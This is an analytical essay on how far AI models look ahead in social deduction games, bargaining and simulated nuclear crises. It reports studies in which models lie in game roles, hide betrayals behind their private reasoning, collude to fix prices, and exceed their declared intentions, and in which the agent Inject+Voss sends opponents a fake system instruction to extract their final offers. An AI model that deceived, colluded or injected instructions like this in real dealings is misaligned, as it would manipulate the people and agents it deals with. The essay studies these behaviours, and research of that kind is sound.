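| Baron | Evil (minion) | Changes the mix of good characters before play begins |
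| Scarlet Woman | Evil (minion) | Becomes the Demon if the Demon dies while at least five players are alive |

An evil player normally pretends to be a good character and invents the information that character would have received. The invented information has to fit what other players have already reported and what they will report later. The rules give liars some help, because certain powers give good players false information. A good player may also be the Drunk, who wrongly believes they are a different character. Two contradictory reports therefore don't prove that anyone is lying, and the good team has to weigh several days of doubtful evidence together.

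### What a 430-point lead means

Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games. In each game, one model played every good character and another played every evil one. According to the benchmark's description, quoted in the newsletter *AI #194*, the models then swapped sides and replayed the same deal, so neither benefited from being dealt better characters.

Patel ranked the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula gives it a winning chance of

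P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 anywhere in the ranking. A 430-point lead means odds of 10<sup>430/400</sup>, or about 11.9 to 1, in Astra's favor, which is a probability of 92 percent (11.9 / 12.9).

Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that Astra is 580 Elo points above GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI released in March, which makes Astra a 97 percent favourite. Since Astra is 430 points above Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 must be 150 points below Opus, and Opus should beat it 70 percent of the time. Elo assumes that odds multiply, so Opus's odds of 2.37 to 1 against GPT-5.4 and Astra's odds of 11.9 to 1 against Opus imply that Astra should have odds of about 28 to 1 against GPT-5.4.

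The 92 percent is therefore a prediction from the ratings, and Astra's actual share of wins against Opus 4.6 may differ. Lopsided results also make a gap hard to measure. If one model beat another in 18 games out of 20, the formula would put the gap at 382 points, but 19 wins would put it at 512. Ratings are steadier because they draw on games against many opponents, but their margins of error are still wide. Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking in which models play the same game, gives its top model, Kimi K2.6, a margin of 105 points either way after 34 matches. Luck of that kind might explain a lead of 50 points, but not one of 430.

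### The Baron who volunteered to die

In the first of two games that Patel describes in detail, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, was pretending to be the Investigator. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power takes effect before the game begins and isn't lost if the Baron dies. Alex whispered to Harper, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

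Harper accused Alex as planned, and the good players executed him. The real Undertaker then learned that Alex had been the Baron and announced that Harper's information must be genuine. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, killed good players night after night, and won.

For the whole plan to work, five things had to happen:

- The town had to execute Alex on Harper's word.
- A good player had to be the Undertaker and live long enough to learn who Alex was.
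- The Undertaker had to tell the others.
- The others had to conclude that Harper was honest.
- Their trust had to survive everything that came up later.

Alex's whisper covers the execution, the Undertaker's discovery and the gain in trust, a span of about one day and one night. It contains no predictions about later days, and Alex didn't need any, because trust is useful to a Demon in almost any situation. A player can value it, like an extra rook in chess, without working out how it will help.

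Accepting a loss for a later gain suggests lookahead, but this loss was small. The Baron's power had already taken effect, and Alex could keep talking after he died. If the game had contained no Undertaker, the evil team would have lost a vote and a living minion and might still have gained some credit for Harper. The plan was therefore worth trying even if Astra's forecast was poor.

How much the Undertaker's news should raise the good team's trust in Harper depends on how often they think an evil player would get a teammate executed this way. Suppose they had given Harper a 70 percent chance of being good. A real Investigator knows that one of two players is the minion, so the first one the town executes will be the minion half the time. If the good players think an evil player would get a teammate executed this way only 5 percent of the time, the news is ten times as likely with an honest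 Harper as with a lying one, and their trust should rise to 96 percent. If their estimate is 25 percent, trust should rise only to 82 percent, and if it is 50 percent, trust should stay at 70 percent.

The right response thus depends on how often evil players sacrifice their teammates. Opus 5.5's Undertaker treated the news as conclusive, which would be reasonable if evil players never made such sacrifices. The trick should work less well each time the same players see it.

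### The trap for the Saint

In the other game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good one. Harper, a good player, was the Saint and had to warn four others on the third day that executing a Saint would end the game at once. Later, with Harper's encouragement, the town correctly identified Jules as the Demon. One of Jules's minions noted in her private reasoning that if Jules died, she would inherit the Demon role of Imp and the "town wouldn't have any way to know".

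She joined the attack on Jules but said the town should execute Harper the next day if the game continued after Jules's death. She reasoned that Jules would then not have been the Demon, and Harper's claim to be the Saint would be the last thing left unexplained. Harper called this a "fair deal". Jules used his last words to urge the town to hold Harper to it.

The plan extends over two executions, but most of it required no guesswork:

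| What had to happen | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| The town executes Jules | Voters who already wanted to |
| The minion becomes the Demon and the game continues | The rules |
| Harper survives the night | The minion, who now chooses the victim |
| The town concludes that Jules was not the Demon | The voters |
| The town executes Harper | Voters who had heard Harper agree to it |
| The evil team wins | The rules |

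The minion had to make only two difficult predictions: how people would interpret the continuing game, and whether they would then vote against Harper. She improved her chances on both by offering the interpretation in advance and getting Harper to accept it in public. Thomas Schelling's coalition leader did something similar by promising on television to leave the government, but the minion got Harper to make the damaging commitment instead of making it herself.

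This shows more impressive foresight than the Baron's sacrifice. A loyal minion would naturally have defended Jules, which would have kept the evil team's strongest member alive for another day. This minion helped to kill him because of how the rules would apply and what the voters would do afterwards. She also had to devise the plan during the game, because nobody knew at the start that the town would corner Jules or that a suspected Saint would be leading the attack.

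The good players made an elementary mistake, however. Suppose they were 80 percent sure that Jules was the Demon and saw a 25 percent chance that a minion was waiting to inherit. The probability that Jules was the Demon and the game continued would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The probability that he wasn't the Demon and the game continued would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the game didn't end, there would therefore still be a 50 percent chance that they had just killed the Demon. Harper accepted a test that couldn't distinguish between the two cases. An Undertaker could have done so by identifying the dead player as the Imp, so the minion was also relying on no Undertaker being alive.

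Opus 4.6 was much the weaker of the two models, and a group of experienced players would probably have thought of the Scarlet Woman. Patel also chose these games because they were striking. Blanco reports that the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so somebody could count how often models propose such schemes, how often they fail, and how often a simpler lie would have worked as well.

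### Are the best models better liars or better detectives?

A model can win at Clocktower by deceiving well or by seeing through deception. Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead comes from games on the good side, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equal when they play evil. Patel, quoted in *AI #194*, gives a reason. He found that OpenAI's models have become much more sceptical of any single piece of evidence and weigh it against everything else from the past several days. Anthropic's models tend to take what others report at face value.

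The two games fit this description, since a Claude model was the victim in both. The good team let one fact settle a question that it should have left open. In the first game that fact was the Undertaker's discovery, and in the second it was that the game continued. Patel writes that the games also show the limits of current models' long-term strategy, and this is a clear example. The players remembered what had happened on earlier days, but they failed at plan persistence because they stopped considering that their explanation of those events might be wrong.

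A win rate alone doesn't separate one model's skill at detecting lies from its opponent's skill at lying. If model X, playing good, beats model Y 80 percent of the time, X may be an excellent detective or Y may be a terrible liar. Swapping sides doesn't settle this, because the return games compare X's lying with Y's detecting. Separating the skills requires comparing X and Y as detectives against the same liars, and as liars against the same detectives. A round robin, in which every model plays every other, can provide both comparisons, and Blanco says that Patel's ranking games formed one. But each comparison rests on only part of the 386 games, so models that seem "almost equal" at lying could still differ modestly.

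Clocktower Radio's figures show how uncertain such comparisons are. Its top two models have nearly the same rating. Kimi K2.6 won 76 percent of its games as good and 74 percent as evil over 34 matches, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88 and 58 percent over 26. Kimi may be the better liar and MiMo the better detective, but chance could easily account for the gap in each role, because with so few matches it is little more than its standard error.

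Win rates also don't show whether a good team won by working out who was evil or by persuading the others. A player may identify the Demon on the second day but fail to get the votes. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a set of Werewolf and Avalon games that tests these skills separately. In some tasks, a model has to infer hidden roles from the discussion, while others measure whether its messages change the group's later votes. Separate tests would also be useful for the evil team, because a minion may write convincing messages without being able to predict what the other players will believe the next day.

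### When talking helps, and when it doesn't

Huang and Xiao (2026) tested whether discussion helps language-model agents identify their hidden enemies in Mafia, the simpler ancestor of Clocktower. Their results appear in a survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In all nine line-ups tested, with between 8 and 46 players, agents who all spoke at the same time did better than agents who said nothing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the agents took turns, possibly because later speakers follow earlier ones. Ten players may then contribute only two or three independent opinions.

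In a society of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones. A model's success at Clocktower may therefore depend a good deal on how its harness organises the conversation, and changing the speaking order might help the liars as much as using a better model would.

Huang and Xiao also let societies pass notes about strategy from one generation to the next. After sixty generations, the societies with notes scored below those without them. The agents evidently wrote down lessons that didn't help, or applied them where they didn't fit. This matters for long deceptions because a player keeping a story straight for days also depends on notes about what has happened and what to do next.

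The length of a game can change which model looks best. John Nash and three other mathematicians devised the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every winner eventually has to abandon an ally. When language models played it in January 2026, their ranking in short games reversed in long ones. The reversal may reflect foresight, because a player who grabs what is available can win quickly, while a longer game gives the others time to respond. However, a longer game also brings more rules to track and more chances to make an illegal move, which could also explain the reversal.

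The models in that experiment could write private thoughts, and in 107 cases these contradicted what they told the other players. One model planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray Blue, while assuring Yellow that the two of them could win together. This is stronger evidence of deliberate deception than the broken promises in Diplomacy, some of which may have been mistakes, but it shows only a short plan for a betrayal.

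Rankings in Werewolf have changed too. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranked GPT-5 clearly first, using separate Elo ratings for different roles. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places when Google's Game Arena added the game in early 2026. Each contest had its own rules and used the models available at the time, so the changes at the top can't show whether one company's models have a lasting talent for deceit.

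### Teams of identical copies

All the players on a Clocktower Bench team are copies of one model. *AI #194* objects that a model may find it easier to coordinate with copies of itself than with other models, and that it might recognise those copies. It suggests repeating the experiment with different models in different seats.

Copies can agree without talking. In Artificial Wasteland's November 2026 experiment *The Same Dice*, forty copies of a Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all forty picked 37. When told to choose a number that few others would, 18 picked 60. They had looked for something random to base their choice on, and had all found the same identifier in their surroundings. An evil team with this much in common starts with an advantage over human conspirators. Jules may have understood the minion's trap without explanation because he would have thought of it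 himself.

Similarity between players can hurt the good team. Suppose six good players are left, four votes are enough for an execution, and a certain lie has a 30 percent chance of fooling each player. If they judge independently, the lie fools at least four of them about 7 percent of the time. If they all reason identically, it fools all six 30 percent of the time. Copies of the same model fall somewhere in between, because they have different characters and have heard different whispers. The Saint trap needed a majority to make the same mistake about the continuing game, and a table of different models might well have included one player who pointed out the error.

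Teams of identical models could therefore make conspiracies look stronger than they would be among different models, because the liars could coordinate more easily and their victims would share their blind spots. Different models would have to build trust and learn each other's habits, which Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes as a weakness of current agents. They work well together when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

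Little of the evidence involves human players. Visitors to the benchmark's website can play against the models, but Patel's ranking comes from games between models. We therefore can't infer from Astra's 92 percent chance against Opus 4.6 how it would do against eight friends who have played together for years. The friends would know how the others behave when lying, they might remember that a Baron was sacrificed in last week's game, and they could notice that one player writes unusually tidy explanations.

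### Did the written plan cause the move?

Much of the appeal of these games is that we can read the players' reasoning. The minion in the Saint game wrote about inheriting the Demon's role before she proposed the deal. That order is consistent with a plan, but the four-in-a-row experiments showed that models can also write out long sequences of possible moves that have no effect on what they do.

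Models can also do a good deal of thinking without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without any written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, though plausible values range from 8 minutes to an hour. Working out that a dead Baron would make Harper look honest doesn't take a person that long. Astra might therefore have settled on the sacrifice before writing about it, and its written thoughts may leave out part of the plan.

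Researchers could replay the vote on Jules with the minion's note about becoming the Imp removed, and again with an equally long but irrelevant passage removed instead. If the minion defended Jules more often only when the note was missing, the written plan was influencing her vote.

### Inventing a trick or remembering it

Betraying a teammate to win trust is so common in Mafia that players call it "bussing". Clocktower players have also discussed at length which minions the evil team can spare and what to suspect when a Demon's execution doesn't end the game. If a model's training data covers a large part of the internet, it probably includes this advice. The model still has to recognise the right moment and get its teammates to cooperate, but that takes less foresight than inventing the manoeuvre.

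In some experiments, the models' instructions include part of the strategy. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), which uses the game Avalon, instructed evil players to pretend to be good, spread confusion with subtle misdirection, and keep up the disguise in discussion while voting to make missions fail. A model that did all this would be following directions, and the interesting part would be how well it adapted them to what the other players said.

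Testing models on a game that few people have written about can reduce the role of memory. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure card-based adventure game for this reason, and checks whether models improve over repeated attempts. Blood on the Clocktower is too popular for that, but it is easy to modify. For example, the Baron's power could last only while he was alive, and his death could give every good player an extra piece of information two days later. Accusing him would still win the Demon just as much trust the next morning, so a model repeating familiar advice would offer him up, while a model that looked ahead to the third day would sacrifice someone else.

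## How far ahead do models think when they bargain?

Nobody can calculate the best move in Diplomacy or Blood on the Clocktower, so it is hard to say how far a model falls short. Some kinds of bargaining do have a best move that can be calculated, and economists have long compared people's behaviour with it.

### Bargaining that can be solved backwards

Suppose Nora and Sam have three rounds to divide a pie. Nora proposes a split in the first and third rounds, and Sam proposes one in the second. Each delay shrinks the pie to 80% of its size, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

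Backward induction starts with the third round. Sam would get nothing by refusing, so Nora can demand almost everything. In the second round, Sam has to offer her 0.8 of the pie, which is what waiting is worth to her, and he keeps 0.2. That share is worth 0.16 a round earlier, so Nora opens by offering him 0.16 and keeps 0.84.

How much Nora should offer depends heavily on the number of rounds. With only two, Sam would make the last proposal, so Nora would have to offer him 0.8 at the start. Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no last round in 1982. If whoever proposes can expect a share x, the other player can get 0.8x by waiting a round and then proposing, so the proposer has to offer that much. Then x = 1 − 0.8x, and Nora keeps 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

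People's opening offers are usually higher than the calculated one. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka each played ten games against either another person or GPT-5.4, with up to three rounds to divide 100 points. After each delay, points kept 60 percent of their value for the first proposer and 40 percent for the other player. In the second round, the other player would have to offer 60 and keep 40, which is worth 16 to them in the first round, so the calculated opening offer is again 16. Almost nobody offered 16, and the average offer was 41.7 to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4.

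Earlier experiments gave similar results. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found in 1989 that people often refuse an offer and then propose a split that would give them less than the offer they refused. Economists usually interpret this as punishing unfairness. According to Fu and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Heggedal and McKay found that the number of rounds made no difference to people's behaviour and the cost of delay had only small and mixed effects. A player who worked backwards would respond strongly to both.

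### GPT-5.4's costly refusals

GPT-5.4 also departed from the calculated solution of 16, opening with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. This was probably the better choice. In the standard version of the game, people accepted about 86 percent of its opening offers, so keeping 60 points earned it about 52 on average, not counting later rounds. An offer of 16 would have done as well only if people had accepted it 62 percent of the time, which seems unlikely when one in seven refused 40. The model may have predicted this resistance or just picked a number that sounded reasonable.

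GPT-5.4 turned down 41 of the 260 opening offers that people made to it. In its counteroffers, it proposed to keep an average of about 42 points, which would be worth about 17 after the delay. In 40 of the 41 cases, the counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused.

Suppose the other player offers the model 30 points. To do better in the next round, the model would have to keep more than 75, leaving the other player less than 25. That player could expect up to 100 points in the last round, worth 60 at that stage, and would have little reason to agree. Looking one round ahead is enough to see that the model should accept the 30 points.

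People made the same kind of refusal in all 18 cases when they faced GPT-5.4 and in 11 of 15 when they faced each other. The model may have copied a human taste for fairness rather than failed to look ahead. It remembered nothing from one game to the next, so its refusals weren't part of a plan to teach people to offer more. People's offers fell over the ten games anyway.

### One good offer or a planned sequence

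In most negotiations, neither side knows the other's limit. A negotiator can then gain by planning a series of concessions, and the best opening offer may differ from the best offer to make if only one were allowed.

Suppose you are selling a painting to a buyer who values it at either $100 or $60, with equal probability. You can name one price today and another next month. Waiting a month halves the buyer's benefit from a deal and costs you 10 percent of the price.

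If you could make only one offer, your best price would be $60, which the buyer will certainly pay. Asking for $100 would earn only $50 on average. With two offers, you can ask for $80 today and $60 next month. A buyer who values the painting at $100 gains $20 by accepting today. Waiting would gain them $40, but the delay reduces its value to $20, so they have no reason to wait. You get $80 half the time and otherwise a late $60, worth $54 to you, for an average of $67. If you asked for $95 today, even a buyer who values the painting at $100 would wait for the lower price, and you would earn only $54.

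An experimenter could test whether a model plans its concessions by changing how much waiting costs the buyer. If waiting cost only 10 percent, the keener buyer would refuse anything above $64 today. The best two-step plan would then earn the seller $59, so it would be better to ask for $60 immediately. A seller who plans ahead should therefore cut the opening price from $80 to $60, even though the painting and its value to the buyer haven't changed.

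Estimating the other side's limit is only part of planning several moves ahead. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reproduces the private notes of a model that was buying from a seller whose costs it couldn't see. The model first assumed that the seller's cost was $300. After the seller came down by $50, the model decided that the seller was holding firm and raised its estimate to $350. To plan a sequence of moves, the model would also need to consider what the seller could infer from its next offer about how much it could pay.

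### Bargaining with a hidden limit

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied the cost of waiting in a more complicated negotiation. A manufacturer makes a product for 30 a unit, and a shop sells it for 60. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. The two sides exchange messages and take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

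A shop with high demand has a reason to claim that its demand is low, because it would then pay less. The claim alone proves nothing, but willingness to wait is evidence of low demand, because a high-demand shop loses more profit by waiting. In equilibrium, if the manufacturer makes the first offer, a high-demand shop accepts it at once. A low-demand shop refuses and makes a counteroffer in the second round, so the manufacturer can infer from the refusal that demand is low. If the shop makes the first offer, they agree immediately. Across the conditions of the main experiment, agreement should take 1.25 rounds on average.

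Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played against copies of themselves. They took 2.98 rounds on average. The table shows how much of the greatest possible joint profit they achieved, before and after subtracting the cost of delay:

| Players | Rounds | Before delay costs | After delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model of each company | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
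| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The strongest models found better contracts by bargaining longer, but the delay cancelled out the whole advantage. In 19.2 percent of their negotiations, the weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, which a single subtraction would have revealed. The strongest models never did this.

Models settled slightly sooner when delay reduced their profit more. When both sides kept 90 percent of their profit after each delay, they took 3.39 rounds on average. When the shop kept only 40 percent, they took 2.63. A shop that settles in the third round then keeps 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of its profit. Neither side can settle alone, and refusing a greedy first offer may be sensible. But both sides were copies of the same model, and neither seems to have opened with terms that the other would accept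 at once.

The cost of waiting had a much larger effect on how the profit was divided, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variation. Working backwards would produce such an effect, but so would a simple rule of pressing harder when the other side would lose a lot by waiting.

### What extra reasoning changes

If models bargain badly because they don't look far enough ahead, more reasoning might help. In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had models play three cooperative or partly competitive games against copies of themselves, in English, German and Italian, with reasoning switched on or off. In one game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide objects they value differently. Suppose the objects are a book, two hats and two balls. Each ball is worth 4 points to the first player and 1 to the second, the book is worth 0 to the first and 6 to the second, and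 each hat is worth 1 to both. If the first player takes both balls and a hat, and the second takes the book and the other hat, they get 9 and 7 points, the highest possible total. The players talk for up to five turns and then submit their claims secretly. If the claims conflict, both get nothing.

With reasoning, GPT-5's average score rose 31.4 points, from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100. That is a 51 percent improvement, at almost four times the cost, or nearly 300 percent more. The study's summary incorrectly gives these increases as 31.4 percent and nearly 400 percent. Claude 4 gained 24 points and Qwen-3 gained 56, while a version of Llama trained to reason scored 21 points lower than the ordinary one.

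Reasoning helped GPT-5 most at Deal or No Deal, where its average score over the three languages rose from 29 to 84. In the other two games, it already scored well without reasoning, with 71 at arranging objects on a grid and 83 at choosing what to keep in a sinking balloon. The scores combine how often the players finished a game within the rules with how good the result was for the pair, so a model couldn't raise its score by getting the better of its partner. Reasoning therefore helped GPT-5 follow instructions, add up values and find trades that suited both sides.

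Hakimov and colleagues conclude that reasoning also lets models adapt their strategy as they go, but their evidence for this is weak. They studied how models plan by looking for words such as "maybe" and "however" in the reasoning before the first turn, which can't show how a plan changes later. They also had no access to GPT-5's reasoning.

In the supply-chain experiment, Liang and Xu also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. More reasoning led to faster agreements, but it didn't significantly change how the two sides divided the profit. The buyer and seller were both copies of GPT-5.2, so any better tactics would have helped both.

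### Several issues and the option to walk away

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between negotiating agents with different strategies. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for 451 agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, so differences in their results came from the instructions. In the final round, every agent faced every other agent twice in each of several scenarios. The whole competition included 180,098 negotiations.

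In one negotiation, the agents bargained only over the price of a chair. In two others, over a flat and a job, they had several issues to settle and could both gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for moving in earlier. Each agent could also walk away without a deal.

Another model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, but they earned less per deal in the negotiations over several issues. Dominant agents got more from each deal but reached fewer. For example, an agent that gets 45 points from a deal and closes 90 percent of them would average 40.5 points, while one that gets 55 and closes 60 percent would average 33. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was told to win by ruthless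 tactics. Other agents walked out on it so often that it also did poorly at getting value for itself.

A bargainer whose proposals are often refused can still do well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially designed statistical programs in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals that others frequently refused. The language models made more cautious proposals and earned about as much as people did. An agent that tries too hard to avoid refusals may never learn how much the other side would have given up.

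NegoMate, the overall winner of the competition, had to prepare in writing before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by ranking its goals, guessing the other side's priorities, comparing possible strategies and deciding when to walk away. In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, NegoMate reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 1 percent for creating joint value and the top 7 percent for claiming value. Preparation evidently helps, but a person had worked out what NegoMate should prepare. The result doesn't show that the model would have prepared this way unprompted, or that it planned its concessions in advance.

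Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, avoided the need to look ahead. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list three offers, from their opening one to their best and final one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. An agent that knows the other side's final offer can hold out for it. Opponents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 4 percent of agents to deal with, but they couldn't refuse to meet it again or warn others. Reputation mattered in the competition only through these ratings, which counted towards the final ranking.

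### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real goods on behalf of employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled without consulting the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods.

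Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, a random half of the agents used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rest used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people the agents represented barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

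Opus's better prices may have had little to do with planning. It advertised a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Most of the $30 gap came from the asking price. In another deal between two Opus agents, the seller asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer offered $55, the seller suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Each step follows a rule that doesn't require looking ahead. A buyer who expected the seller to split the difference could have offered $45 and paid $60.

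Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but their owners had asked for about $26 more in the interviews, which explained nearly all of the difference in sale prices.

### Pacts that depend on the next deal

When agents meet repeatedly, they have to consider how a deal today will affect later ones. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. Nobody told the agents to collude, but models from 2025 agreed on minimum prices and took turns. An agent that lets a rival go first gives something up now and benefits only if the rival later returns the favour.

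This suggests some lookahead, but not backward induction. In the last round, sellers have no future cooperation to protect, so each should undercut the others. If everybody expects that, keeping the pact in the seventh round gains nothing either, and the same argument applies back to the first. Agents that cooperate in a game of known length may be looking a few rounds ahead without working back from the end. They may also be imitating cartels they have read about.

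Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran a longer contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each managed a vending machine on the same simulated street for a year and could email each other. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reported in July 2026 that Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15 a drink, then charged $2.14. Opus proposed truces while writing in its private reasoning that it would break them at once to drain its rivals' cash. It broke 11 price agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus finished with an average of $11,182, a record for the test.

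As in So Long Sucker, the written reasoning makes these betrayals look deliberate, but each plan was only a few steps long. It is harder to tell whether Opus considered how breaking a truce would affect later ones. If the same rivals kept signing new truces, Opus had little reason to worry about its reputation, but the 11 broken agreements may come from several runs of the simulation, so they don't show that the same rivals kept signing.

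Opus also offered its rivals cheap stock if they followed its retail prices. This required more foresight than the truces, which a rival could break without losing anything but Opus's goodwill. Breaking this agreement would also end the rival's discount, which gave it a reason to keep its word the following month.

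## Do models anticipate a rival in a simulated political or military crisis?

In a crisis between states, leaders often have to act before they know what the other side will do, and a single misjudgement can decide the outcome. Armed forces and researchers study such decisions with wargames, in which players act as rival governments. Some researchers now use language models as the players.

### A nuclear crisis for two players

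Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes one of the most detailed of these experiments in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One player led a country with better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led a country with a much larger army.

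Each turn, both players went through the same routine. They assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, forecast the opponent's next action, declared what they intended to do, and then chose what to actually do. Both actions took effect at the same time. The players had 30 options, based on the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne also gave each option a number. These are some of them:

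| Points | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to start line |
| 80 | Major conventional operations |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing (move tactical weapons forward) |
| 350 | Nuclear threat |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat against cities |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
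| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory, and the amount depended on the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it led by 5 points of territory. If time ran out first, the side ahead won.

One good move could therefore outweigh many turns of patient play. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and close to defeat. On turn 7 it chose 850 while the other copy chose 350, and won the game.

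### Results with and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The table leaves out the games against copies in its first two rows:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses, deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
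| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Actions within 50 points of the declared intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three that had a deadline. Claude played much the same way in both conditions, averaging 187 points per action without a deadline and 198 with one, while GPT-5.2's average rose from 78 to 200.

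Each record covers only 12 games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its 12 games, there would have been about a 3 percent chance that none fell in the four open-ended ones. The reversal is probably not just luck, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the players read that only "decisive nuclear action" would save them, and in another that they must consider all options because defeat would destroy their country. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But he notes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of one such scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

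### How good were the forecasts?

Claude's average error was 85 points on a scale that goes up to 1000. That is large for the 11 conventional options, which range from a diplomatic protest to all-out war and all lie between 3 and 100. A model that always forecast 50 would be within 50 points of every one of them. Among the nuclear options, 85 points is often smaller than the gap between one option and the next.

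The errors also depend on which opponent each model was predicting. GPT-5.2 made about 280 forecasts, and 80 of them were probably easy because they came from a 40-turn game against a copy of itself in which neither side went above 125. It would be useful to compare the models with a simple rule that predicts the rival will repeat its last action, but Payne doesn't report this comparison.

On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressively its rivals would act by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 was at least 200 points too low in 11 percent of its forecasts, compared with 8 percent for Gemini and 6 percent for Claude.

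Even a perfect forecast in this experiment would involve very little lookahead. Each forecast covered only the action the rival was choosing at that moment, which couldn't depend on the model's own choice that turn. The routine didn't include predicting how the rival would respond on the next turn.

Such a prediction would have been useful, because threats seldom worked. Across 268 actions at the nuclear level, the other side reduced its aggression on the next turn only 25 percent of the time. Claude sometimes wrote that a threat might shock its rival into seeing where the crisis was heading. A model that had learned from earlier turns should have expected the rival to match the threat or escalate further.

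The routine also makes it hard to say how much the models would think about a rival unprompted. Payne describes their reasoning about the opponent as spontaneous, but the instructions required them every turn to judge the opponent's honesty, its skill at forecasting and its understanding of itself, and to explain how their action fitted their forecast. The harness also listed what the rival had declared and done over the previous five turns, and kept a longer record of serious betrayals. A leader who had to remember all this and decide when to think about it would face a harder task.

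### Declarations that arrived too late to deceive

Payne (2026) argues in *Shall we play a game?* that the models built reputations and then exploited them. Claude's actions matched its declared intentions 84 percent of the time when they were below 200 points, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time when they were between 200 and 500. Before one action that went beyond its declaration, Claude reasoned that its rival expected "continued restraint based on my previous responses" and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake.

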